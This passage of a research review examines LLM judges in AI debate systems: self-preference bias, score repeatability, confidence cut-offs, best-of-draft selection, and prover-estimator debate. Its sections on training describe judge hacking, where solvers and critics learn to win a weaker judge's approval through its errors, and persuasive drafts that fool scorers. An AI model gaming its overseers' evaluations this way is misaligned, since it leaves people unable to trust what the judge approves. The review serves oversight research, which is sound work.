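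Some evidence suggests that style contributes to self-preference. When Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite two models' answers in the same style, Llama 3.1 8B's self-preference fell from 18.7 points to 7.2. But the rewriting may also have made the answers more equal in quality, which would lower the figure for a judge that was only guessing.

Researchers could test what causes the bias by having a neutral model rewrite the medical answers in one style and then repeating the ranking. If the bias disappeared, style was the cause. If it remained, they could look at cases where a rival model had recommended the same treatment as the judge. A judge that favours its own beliefs should overrate that rival's answer about as much as its own. Labelling the same answers "yours" and "another's" would show how much of the bias comes from knowing who wrote them.

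A judge may also favour other models' answers over its own. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used only pairs of answers that two reference models had scored within 0.25 points of each other out of 10. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. Its self-preference was how often it chose its own answer both times, minus how often it chose a given answer both times when two other models had written the pair (the baseline). Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19%, against a baseline of 42%. Of the 20 models, eight favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three were close to neutral.

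The figures for individual models warrant some caution. One Qwen model has an overall self-preference of 0.12, but 0.47 or more on each of the three task types that make up 86% of the questions. These figures can't all be right unless its self-preference on the remaining questions was extremely negative.

### Preferring AI work to better human work

Self-preference would be especially harmful in a system that mixes arguments by people and models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on everyday work tasks from Epoch AI, a research group. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, but they preferred their own output to better human work, so quality can't explain the preference.

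A model's apparent preference for its own writing could be a preference for AI writing in general. A hiring study tested this by including résumés from several sources. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025), models preferred résumés they had written to those by people and by other models, even when the researchers controlled for content quality.

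Another possibility is that the models didn't recognise what made the human work better. Hong also found that they struggled to pick out the key findings in research tasks. A model that leaves out a point because it fails to identify it as important is unlikely to score other work higher for including it.

### Errors the author can't see

A model can be a poor judge of its own arguments even if it doesn't inflate their scores. Suppose it writes 100 arguments, of which 30 are flawed. The model and an independent judge both grade them, and both pass all 70 sound arguments. The independent judge detects 80% of the flawed arguments, or 24 of the 30. The model can't detect the flaws in 15 of them because those flaws come from false beliefs that it still holds. It detects 80% of the other 15, or 12.

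| | No filter | Independent judge | Author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound arguments passed | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Flawed arguments passed | 30 | 6 | 18 |
| Share of passed arguments that are sound | 70% | 92% | 80% |

When the model grades its own arguments, it passes three times as many flawed ones as the independent judge does, and raising the threshold would not help much. Even if the model rejected all 15 arguments whose flaws it can detect, only 70 of the 85 it passed would be sound, or 82%. It scores the other 15 flawed arguments as highly as the sound ones, so a stricter threshold would remove both kinds at about the same rate. A higher threshold would work if the model's scores were uniformly inflated.

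The evidence that models have such blind spots is mostly indirect. Chae and colleagues cite research by Roytburg and others that attributes almost 90% of measured self-preference to judges' difficulty assessing answers, especially to hard questions. This suggests that a model judges worst on the questions where it is most likely to have written something wrong. But it also suggests that authorship may not be the main cause of these blind spots. Another model of similar ability would probably find many of the same questions hard, so it might miss the same errors.

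Models can catch at least some of their own mistakes. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the critic ran on the same model as the proposer, and it still helped some weaker judges reject wrong solutions.

One direct test would be to collect wrong answers from two models of similar ability and have both models look for the errors in all of them, unlabeled. If each model missed more errors in its own answers than the other model missed in those same answers, authorship would matter. If both missed the same errors, those errors would simply be hard to see, and having the other model grade instead of the author would help little.

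### Different scores for the same text

Some of a judge's mistakes change from one reading to the next. Prasad and Nguyen, whose debaters bet too much on winning, had a jury of six AI judges, two copies each of three models, decide 60 debates. Two of the three models also debated. They report that identical debates sometimes received different verdicts, and they decided not to rely on the jury for their main findings.

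In at least 18 of the 60 debates, or 30%, two copies of the same model read the same transcript and chose different winners. The jury was unanimous in 23 debates, had one dissenter in 11, had two in 19 and split three to three in 7. In the 11 debates with one dissenter, the other copy of the dissenting model must have voted the opposite way. In the 7 even splits, at least one model's two copies must have disagreed, because pairs of identical votes can't add up to three.

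Researchers have measured repeatability, or how often a judge gives the same text the same score, on several other tasks:

| Source | Judge and task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Rating Roulette* (2025) | Qwen 3, the most repeatable of three judges on a set of chatbot answers | same judgment in all three runs for 61.3% of cases |
| *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) | one judge, 312 computer-made copies of tables | same score in all three runs for 68.6% of copies |
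| *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) | Claude Haiku 4.5, checking models' answers for signs of misalignment | same score in all three runs for 94% of answers |

Repeatability thus varies greatly with the judge and the task, and it also depends on the quality being scored. In *Rating Roulette*, two of the judges gave highly repeatable scores for the coherence of summaries, but no judge gave repeatable scores for fluency.

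Small changes in scores can change which text a system chooses when the texts are similar. The table-copying experiment had eight versions of each of 39 tables. Over the three runs, a version's highest and lowest scores differed by an average of 2.58 points, but the top-scoring version, or group of tied versions, was the same every time for only 16 tables.

Averages over many texts are much steadier than single scores. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, used GPT-4o mini to score 200 cases per task ten times each. The confidence intervals for the average scores were at most 0.021 wide. That was narrow enough to separate strong models from weak ones, although models next to each other in the ranking often differed by 0.021 or less. A judge may therefore be consistent enough to compare two debaters over hundreds of arguments but too inconsistent to decide whether a single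 argument passes a filter.

### What averaging can fix

Averaging several scores for the same argument removes random variation but leaves bias. We can write a score as

score = true quality + bias + random error

The random error differs each time, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so these errors tend to cancel. If they are independent and have a standard deviation of s, the average of n scores has a random error of s/√n. The bias is the same in every score, so it is also the same in their average. For a bias of b, the typical total error is

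√(b² + s²/n)

Suppose a judge rates its own arguments half a point too high on average, with a standard deviation of one point. The typical error is 1.12 for one score, 0.71 for the average of four and 0.56 for the average of 16. Averaging more scores never brings the error below 0.5. If the judge misses a flaw every time, averaging doesn't remove that error either.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of 12 AI judges of student essays, distinguishes a judge's severity (its tendency to score too low or too high) from its dependability (how reproducible its scores are). In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Claude Haiku 4.5 was highly dependable, but the study's two judges agreed with an alpha of only 0.627.

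Designers can also make scores more repeatable by lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, but this may hide the judge's uncertainty. If a judge would give an argument 6 on half of its readings and 8 on the other half, a temperature of zero might produce 8 every time. The designer would then not see that the scores had been evenly split.

### Remedies

The medical rankings suggest that countering self-preference requires a judge from another model family, not just a different model. Ansari and colleagues included two models from each of four companies. Judges ranked their own company's two answers 1.27 positions higher than judges from other companies did. Half of the rankings behind that figure are of the judge's own answer and half are of the other model's, so if models favoured only themselves, the average would be about 0.6. Ansari and colleagues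 say their analysis can't separate self-preference from preference for the company's other model. But if it weights all these rankings equally, models must favour the other model nearly as much as themselves.

The outside judge doesn't have to be as capable as the author. In the example with 30 flawed arguments, the author caught 12, so an outside judge would be an improvement if it caught more than 12 without rejecting more sound arguments. But a designer has to check that it does, as Han and colleagues' test of a replacement scorer showed.

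A panel of judges can help with blind spots if its members have different ones. Suppose the filter drops any argument that either of two judges rejects, and each judge independently misses 20% of the flaws it can detect. Using the author model as both judges would pass about 16 of the 30 flawed arguments. The author and one independent judge would pass about 4, and two independent judges about 1. Real judges do worse because they share many errors, which is probably why averaging 15 AI judges of debate speeches was no better than using the best one alone.

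If the panel's scores are averaged instead, it makes sense to leave out the model that wrote the argument and any other model from its family. On a panel of eight, an eighth of the author's bias would remain in the averaged score, so the average bias of 1.22 positions in the medical study would shrink to about 0.15. On a panel of two, half of the bias would remain.

Hiding authorship is worth doing because it takes almost no effort and prevents the shift that Chae and colleagues produced with labels. A designer can do this by asking for the score in a new conversation, with a prompt that doesn't call the argument "yours". That won't hide the author's style. Having another model rewrite the arguments would hide it, but the rewriting could repair a bad argument or damage a good one, so someone would need to compare a sample with the originals.

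The evidence on rubrics is mixed. Ansari and colleagues found almost the same bias when judges had five criteria (1.22 positions) as when they had none (1.26). Yang and colleagues had the judge choose the better answer on each of five criteria, and the answer that won more criteria won overall. This reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% among the most biased models. The results may differ because Ansari and colleagues' judges could rank the answers however they liked after scoring the criteria, whereas in Yang and colleagues' method the criteria decided the winner.

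Even a binding rubric removed only about a third of the bias, and it would help little when a model can't detect its own errors. If a model treats a false premise as true, it will give the argument full marks for accuracy, whether accuracy is one of five criteria or the only one. Checking the premise against a source the model didn't write is more likely to expose the error.

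## Using a score to filter: thresholds, combination, selection and training

A filter with a cut-off only removes arguments, so its errors are the ones already in the score. Picking the highest-scoring of several drafts also favours drafts that the score overrates, and training a debater on the score teaches it to write such drafts. The same score can therefore be good enough for one use and harmful in another.

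### Setting a cut-off

The obvious way to set a cut-off is to take the score at face value, accepting verdicts with a confidence of at least 90% to get 90% reliability, but this can fall well short of the target. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) tested it with GPT-4 as a judge of which of two summaries people would prefer. Across 1,000 random divisions of the data, the accepted verdicts reached 90% agreement with people in only 42.0% of the divisions. For pairs of chatbot answers, with a target of 85%, the method succeeded in 0.1%.

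Their own method uses about 500 cases that people have labelled. It starts with a very high cut-off, such as 0.999, and counts the labelled cases above it where the judge disagrees with people. That count depends partly on chance, so the method calculates the highest true rate of disagreement that is plausible given the count (an upper confidence bound). If the bound is within the target, the method lowers the cut-off a little and repeats the calculation. It stops when the bound exceeds the target and keeps the last cut-off that met it.

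Suppose a designer will tolerate a 10% rate of disagreement between the judge and people, and a 10% risk that the labelled sample is misleading. If they disagree on five of 100 labelled cases above the cut-off, the upper bound on the disagreement rate is 9.1% and the cut-off passes. With six disagreements, the bound is 10.3% and the cut-off fails. Stricter targets need more labels. Even with no disagreements, it takes 22 labelled cases above the cut-off to establish a rate below 10%, and 230 to establish a rate below 1%.

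The method guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that

P(judge agrees with people, given confidence above the cut-off) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the tolerated disagreement and δ is the risk of a misleading sample. With both set to 0.1, Jung and colleagues met the target in 90.8% of the divisions and kept 55.7% of the summary comparisons. They also tried stopping where the observed rate met the target, with no margin for luck. With GPT-4 this succeeded only 47.5% of the time, which makes sense, because an estimate without a margin is too optimistic about half the time.

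The guarantee holds even when the score is poor, but the filter then keeps few cases. GPT-4's stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.55 for predicting whether people would agree with its judgment. Jung and colleagues got 0.72 to 0.76 by showing the judge examples of five annotators' choices, one annotator at a time, and averaging the five probabilities. The comparisons their filter rejected were also harder for people. On average, 82% of annotators chose the majority answer on those comparisons, compared with 90% on the ones it kept.

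More confident verdicts aren't always more reliable, however. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (Jin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4's agreement with people sometimes fell as its confidence rose. The search for a cut-off starts with the most confident verdicts, so a cluster of errors among them can end it almost immediately and leave the filter with hardly any cases. Jin and colleagues trained a small network to rank the verdicts, and its rankings met the target more often than the usual confidence measures did.

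Agreement with people may also be the wrong target for a debate system, since people disagree so much about argument quality. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, limited the rate of actual errors instead. Their judge decides whether another model has answered a factual question correctly. If the judge is unsure, it searches the web and tries again, and if it is still unsure it gives no verdict. This table shows the coverage of one judge, Qwen3 14B:

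| Highest error rate allowed | Easier questions, answers by Qwen3 8B | Harder questions, answers by Qwen3 8B | Harder questions, answers by Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | 2% | 0% |
| 10% | 78% | 26% | 7% |
| 20% | 100% | 86% | 53% |

The average error rate stayed within the limit in every setting. But coverage fell sharply when the questions were harder or the answers came from a stronger model, and those are the cases where people want debate. At the 20% limit, web searches raised the judge's coverage of the harder questions in the middle column from 35% to 86%.

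The proof applies only to cut-offs chosen in advance. The method instead tries many pairs of cut-offs on the labelled cases and keeps the pair with the highest coverage, so the proof does not cover the cut-offs it actually uses. Badshah and colleagues also report a stricter version that corrects for this.

### When topics or models change

These guarantees assume that new cases come from the same population as the labelled ones. Suppose a judge's accepted verdicts are right 95% of the time on history and 75% of the time on economics. If 80% of the accepted cases are about history, 91% of the verdicts are right. If the share of history falls to 30%, only 81% are right, even with the same judge and cut-off.

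Cut-offs can still work after some changes in the data. Jung and colleagues set cut-offs using answers from one group of chatbots and tested them on answers from other chatbots. The cut-offs still met the target more than 90% of the time. When Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches after three months, many of the top results had changed, but the old cut-offs still kept errors within the limit.

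In both tests the kind of question stayed the same. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) warns that its bounds may loosen when the topic or the wording of the prompt differs from the labelled cases. Changing the model can also matter more than Jung and colleagues' result suggests. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) found that reusing one set of labelled cases for different models can distort estimates of their accuracy, and that it distorts comparisons between the models most. If one debater fools a judge more often than another does, a shared cut-off will pass more of that debater's bad arguments.

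One remedy, from *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), is to set a separate cut-off for each known kind of case and a cautious one for anything unfamiliar. A designer could also test whether an old judge still works in a new area, but passing is only weak evidence that it does. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which proposes such a test, warns against treating a judge as approved merely because the test didn't reject it.

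### Confidence as a trigger for debate

A designer can also use a cut-off to decide which questions are worth debating. Fan, Yoon and Ji (2026), in *iMAD*, found that confidence alone is a poor guide. They compared a single model's answers with the answers after a multi-agent debate:

| Questions | Debate corrected the answer | Debate spoiled the answer | Right both times | Wrong both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
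| Medical exams | 11.9% | 6.6% | 70.0% | 11.5% |
| School mathematics | 19.1% | 14.0% | 57.3% | 9.6% |
| Questions about images | 4.9% | 3.4% | 84.9% | 6.8% |

Debating every question used roughly four to six times as many tokens and raised accuracy on the medical questions from 76.6% to 81.9%. A perfect trigger, which started a debate only when the debate would correct an error, would have raised accuracy to 88.5%.

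Confidence falls short as a trigger for debate partly because models are often as confident in wrong answers as in right ones. Even a perfect detector of wrong answers would trigger many debates that don't help, because the single model got 23.4% of the medical questions wrong and debate failed to correct about half of those. The trigger has to predict whether debate will help rather than whether the answer is right.

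Fan and colleagues have the model answer, argue against its own answer, and state its confidence in each side. A small classifier then combines the stated confidence with 41 features of the question and the text, such as hedging words. The method used up to 92% fewer tokens than the systems they compared it with and raised accuracy by up to 13.5%. But they trained the classifier on whether answers were correct, so it learned only indirectly which errors a debate can fix.

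Confidence can still work as a trigger for debate on a particular task, as it did in the study of argument components. A designer can test this by running a debate on every item in a labelled sample. Among the items the trigger would have selected, the designer then counts how many answers debate corrected and how many it made wrong.

### Combining two debaters' confidence

When two models debate and agree, their agreement is evidence that they are right, but it is hard to say how much. Elahi and colleagues combine the confidences using log-odds. For a confidence c, the log-odds are

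ℓ = ln(c ÷ (1 − c))

If the debaters agree, the combined confidence is sig(w(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂)). If they disagree, the system takes the more confident debater's answer, with confidence sig(w|ℓ₁ − ℓ₂|). The function sig turns log-odds back into a probability, and w is a discount for overlapping evidence.

A confidence of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. If two debaters at 0.8 agree and their evidence is independent, w is 1 and the odds multiply to 16 to 1, a confidence of 0.94. If w is 0.5, the combined odds are 4 to 1 and the confidence stays at 0.8, which is right when the second debater has only repeated what the first one knew. If one debater has 0.8 and the other has 0.6 for the opposite answer, the combined confidence in the first debater's answer is 0.73 when w is 1 and 0.62 when w is 0.5.

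The discount matters most when a filter has a fixed cut-off. At a cut-off of 0.9, the undiscounted formula passes an answer if two debaters each give it 0.75 confidence. Elahi and colleagues fitted the discount to labelled data in 120 settings. It was below 1 in 118 of them, with a median of 0.65. At that median, both debaters would need confidence of about 0.84 for the answer to pass.

The formula for agreement also assumes there are only two possible answers, so two wrong debaters must agree. With four options, two debaters who err independently will often choose different wrong answers, which makes agreement stronger evidence that they are right. If errors are spread evenly over the three wrong options, two independent debaters who agree at 0.8 each should have a combined confidence of 0.98. When two debaters agree at 0.4 each, the formula lowers their combined confidence below 0.4, although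 0.4 is well above the 0.25 expected by chance with four options.

Before combining answers, the method replaces a debater's original answer with its post-debate answer only if the debate raised its confidence by more than a threshold. Elahi and colleagues also fit this threshold to labelled data. The rule guards against cases where a model abandons a right answer during debate without becoming more confident.

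The tests covered 30 model pairs, six on each of five datasets, and used both stated confidence and token probabilities. The main measure was accuracy averaged as a filter rejects more and more of the least confident answers. The method's median gain over debating only when the models disagree was 2.2 points with stated confidence and 2.4 with token probabilities. It also significantly beat the best single model and ordinary debate on this measure.

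The method mainly helped identify which answers to trust, and improved the answers themselves less. Relative to the best single model, F1 changed by −0.9 to +3.4 points across datasets, compared with −8.2 to +4.4 for ordinary debate. The discount barely changed the ranking of answers, as expected from multiplying every log-odds by the same number, but it cut the expected calibration error of stated confidence from 0.112 to 0.063.

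Elahi and colleagues tested only pairs of small open models that debated for one round. A single discount is also a compromise, because two debaters may have independent evidence on one question and share a misconception on the next. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), in which AI judges predict the results of experiments on web users, similarly warns that agreement within a panel may reflect shared assumptions rather than independent evidence. Larger panels would therefore need a larger correction.

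### Choosing the best of several drafts

When a debater writes several drafts and submits the one with the highest score, that draft is usually worse than its score suggests. Suppose that each draft's score is its true quality plus an error:

S = Q + E

Let Q and E be independent and normally distributed, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The score then has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected top score is

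1.77 × √2 ≈ 2.5

Quality and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average they contribute equally to any particular score. For a draft that scores s,

expected quality = s × (variance of Q) ÷ (variance of Q + variance of E) = s ÷ 2

The winning draft therefore has an expected quality of 1.25, half its score, and the other half is scoring error in its favor. Scoring the draft again with an independent error would give 1.25 on average.

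Selection still helps, since a draft chosen at random has an expected quality of 0 and the best possible choice would have 1.77. But the winning score tends to overstate the quality of the chosen draft, and a noisier scorer widens the gap. If the variance of the error is 4, the expected top score rises to about 3.9 while the expected quality of the chosen draft falls to 0.8. A designer who compared two scorers by their winning scores would therefore choose the worse one.

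Writing more drafts increases the amount by which the top score overstates quality. With 1,000 drafts and the original variances, the top score averages about 4.6, while the quality of that draft averages about 2.3. Scoring each draft four times and averaging the scores is a better use of effort if the errors are independent. With 16 drafts, this lowers the expected top score to 1.97 and raises the expected quality of the selected draft to 1.58.

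Averaging scores doesn't help if the scorer favors persuasive writing. Suppose E is now a draft's persuasiveness, again unrelated to its quality. The winning draft still has an expected quality of 1.25, but it is also 1.25 standard deviations more persuasive than the average draft, and scoring it again gives the same inflated result. With random errors, the winner would have been no more persuasive than average. The next reader gets an argument that is more convincing than it deserves, and a reader with the scorer's weakness repeats the error, as happened when manipulated detective-story debates swayed AI models and then people.

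It gets worse if persuasive drafts tend to be weaker, perhaps because an exaggerated claim is easier to make exciting. Let the correlation between quality and persuasiveness be −0.5, and suppose the scorer gives persuasiveness twice the weight of quality. The covariance between score and quality is then

1 + 2 × (−0.5) = 0

and choosing the best of 16 drafts achieves nothing. If the scorer gives persuasiveness even more weight, the winning draft is worse on average than one picked at random. Random errors can't do this. They dilute the gain from selection but never reverse it.

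Persuasiveness might also correlate positively with truth, as it did in Khan and colleagues' debates about stories, and selection would then do more good than the arithmetic implies. A designer has to measure the sign of that correlation on questions with known answers. Self-preference matters little here if one model wrote all the drafts and the bias raises all their scores equally, but it can change the winner if the drafts come from different models.

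Kenton and colleagues describe an experiment by Gould and others in which debaters chose the best of several drafts to approximate training with fewer resources. Adding a critic made verdicts more accurate, but selecting the critic's best drafts added little further accuracy.

### Training on a judge's approval

If a judge approves a wrong answer during training, the model learns to give similar answers more often. Judge hacking is when a model learns to win approval through the judge's errors instead of by being right.

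In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues showed how quickly this can happen. They trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge never saw the correct answers and didn't change during training. When it read only the solutions, its approval kept rising while the share of correct solutions peaked and then fell. Its verdicts also became steadily less related to whether the solutions were correct.

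Adding a critic, trained at the same time to argue that the solution was wrong, kept the judge's verdicts accurate for much longer. It also raised the highest accuracy the solver reached on new problems:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Checking against the correct answer | 77.3% |

The critic thus recovered 45% of the gap between training on the judge's approval and training on the correct answers, though this was only about two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued. Without correct answers to check against, no one can tell when the solver is at its best and stop training there.

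A critic can help because it is rewarded for exposing errors that the solver would otherwise exploit. But it can also exploit the judge to win against correct solutions. In early experiments without a word limit, the critic soon won almost every exchange. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle mistakes. Kenton and colleagues think hacking the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training unless designers restrict the players.

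Instructions did not work as a substitute for such limits. Kenton and colleagues told some critics to confirm correct solutions and others to present the strongest case against every solution. After training, both kinds behaved the same way because both received the same reward.

The judge's ability also limited what the critic could achieve. Trained with the correct answers as its signal, the critic learned to recognise wrong solutions accurately but was much slower to learn how to convince the judge. Weakening the judge by stopping it from reasoning at length led the solver to hack it sooner. Letting the solver reply to the critic made up for part of the loss.

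Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar experiment by Wells and others in which the critic increasingly exploited the judge instead of protecting it, although the solver became more accurate. They point out that Wells's model could already solve most of the problems before training, whereas their own still had room to improve. It is unclear whether this explains the different results. Both experiments used mathematics, where a judge can sometimes work out the answer for itself. A judge of moral or political arguments cannot check the answer this way, so it may be easier to exploit.

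Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, asked in October whether the speed and extent of hacking depend on the judge itself or on the ability gap between the judge and the model being trained. Wang trained two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics, using eight judges in 12 combinations, none with a critic. These are the results for the smaller model, before training and after 150 steps. The AUROC column shows how well each judge separated right from wrong answers before training.

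| Judge | AUROC | Answers the judge accepts | Answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.83 | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.76 | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |

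Every judge accepted more answers after training, but none of the models became noticeably more accurate. The share of wrong answers that came to fool a judge was generally smaller for judges with a higher initial AUROC (rank correlation −0.69 over the 12 combinations, 95% confidence interval −0.94 to −0.14). Testing a judge's discrimination before training is therefore worthwhile, but it isn't enough, because even the best judge in the table accepted more answers without a noticeable gain in the model's accuracy.

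Wang's evidence on how quickly judges are fooled is less clear. If the gap mattered most, a judge with a larger lead over the model being trained should take longer to fool. In one comparison planned in advance, the judge with the larger lead was fooled sooner, after about 26 steps instead of 90. But 12 combinations were too few to separate the two explanations, and only one judge was smaller than the model it judged. The results therefore provide little evidence about a weak judge overseeing a much stronger model, which was Kenton and colleagues' concern.

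The judges were only part of the reason for the lack of progress. Training on the correct answers raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points, but the smaller model's gain of 2.2 points was too small to distinguish from chance.

Wang's results also show that a cut-off set before training can accept far more wrong answers later. For the Qwen2.5 3B judge and the smaller model, Wang set a cut-off before training that accepted 80% of right answers and 27% of wrong ones. Late in training, the same cut-off accepted 86% of wrong answers. If a third of all answers were right, 60% of the accepted answers would be right before training, but only 37% late in training, even if the cut-off then accepted every right answer. A cut-off that came with a guarantee before training therefore needs new labels afterwards.

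### A debate about the probabilities

In the designs above, the judge gives one verdict on a whole solution, but more detailed scores may be more informative. In *Automated Data Enrichment using Confidence-Aware Fine-Grained Debate among Open-Source LLMs*, Mao, Hills and colleagues (2025) had models debate which labels applied to social media posts. A separate confidence score for each label distinguished right decisions from wrong ones far better than a single score for the whole response, except where the separate scores were nearly identical.

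*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) makes the probabilities themselves the subject of the debate. Its design addresses a weakness in the original proposal, which is that real debaters can't always locate an error. In Irving and colleagues' example about counting primes, the honest debater could always find the half that contained the error because both sides played perfectly. But a dishonest debater might claim that a huge number has no factors, then divide the possible factors into ten ranges and claim that each contains none. A quick test can show that the number has a factor somewhere, but finding it may be beyond both debaters. The honest debater then knows that one of the ten claims is false but can't say which.

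In prover-estimator debate, the prover answers the question and breaks its argument into subclaims. The estimator gives probabilities for those subclaims. The prover then picks one subclaim, states whether its probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks that subclaim down in turn. This continues until the remaining claim is simple enough for a person to judge. Apart from a multiplier that makes later rounds count for more, the prover's reward in a round is

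direction × (outcome − stated probability)

The direction is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". In the last round, the outcome is 1 if the person judges the claim true and 0 if not. In earlier rounds, the system draws the outcome from the estimator's own probabilities for the smaller subclaims, so the estimator loses if its probabilities in different rounds are inconsistent. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

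Suppose the estimator gives a subclaim 0.9 when its true probability is 0.6. A prover that answers "too high" gains 0.9 if the claim is false and loses 0.1 if it is true, for an average of

0.4 × 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.3

which is exactly the size of the estimator's error. If 0.9 had been right, the prover would have gained nothing on average. Overconfidence therefore costs the estimator something whenever the prover can recognise it, and so does excessive doubt.

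This also deals with the hidden false subclaim. The estimator can give each of the ten subclaims a probability of 0.9 and still be certain that one of them is false, so that the whole argument fails. If the prover can't locate the false subclaim either, it can't gain any reward by correcting the estimates. The prover also receives an initial reward, which is larger when the estimator considers its answer more likely, and this gives it a reason to answer truthfully. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator needs only moderately more computation than the prover to make estimates that the prover can't gain by correcting, provided that each argument has few subclaims at a time.

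The design errs on the side of rejection. An honest prover can be sure of winning only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims have a limited effect on the conclusion. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion may be wrong with probability at most ρε, for some modest number ρ. A claim that most studies support a drug has a ρ of 4 if two thirds of them do, because the claim holds even if a good many of the studies are flawed. A proof with ten essential steps has a ρ of 10, so if each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, the proof can have up to a 10% chance of failing. Some correct arguments can't be put in a stable form, and the estimator can defeat those by doubting every step a little.

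Stability also affects how easily models could learn the game. The honest prover's guaranteed reward is only 1 ÷ ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the argument can be broken down. If ρ is 4 and d is 3, this is 1/256, while a single claim in the last round can win or lose nearly 1. Models might need a very large number of training debates to learn from such a small advantage.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues offer proofs but no experiments. In July 2026 they revised the paper to correct an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability. The proofs assume that the person's judgment in the last round is correct. If debaters learn to steer the discussion towards claims that people misjudge, even consistent probabilities can lead to the wrong answer.
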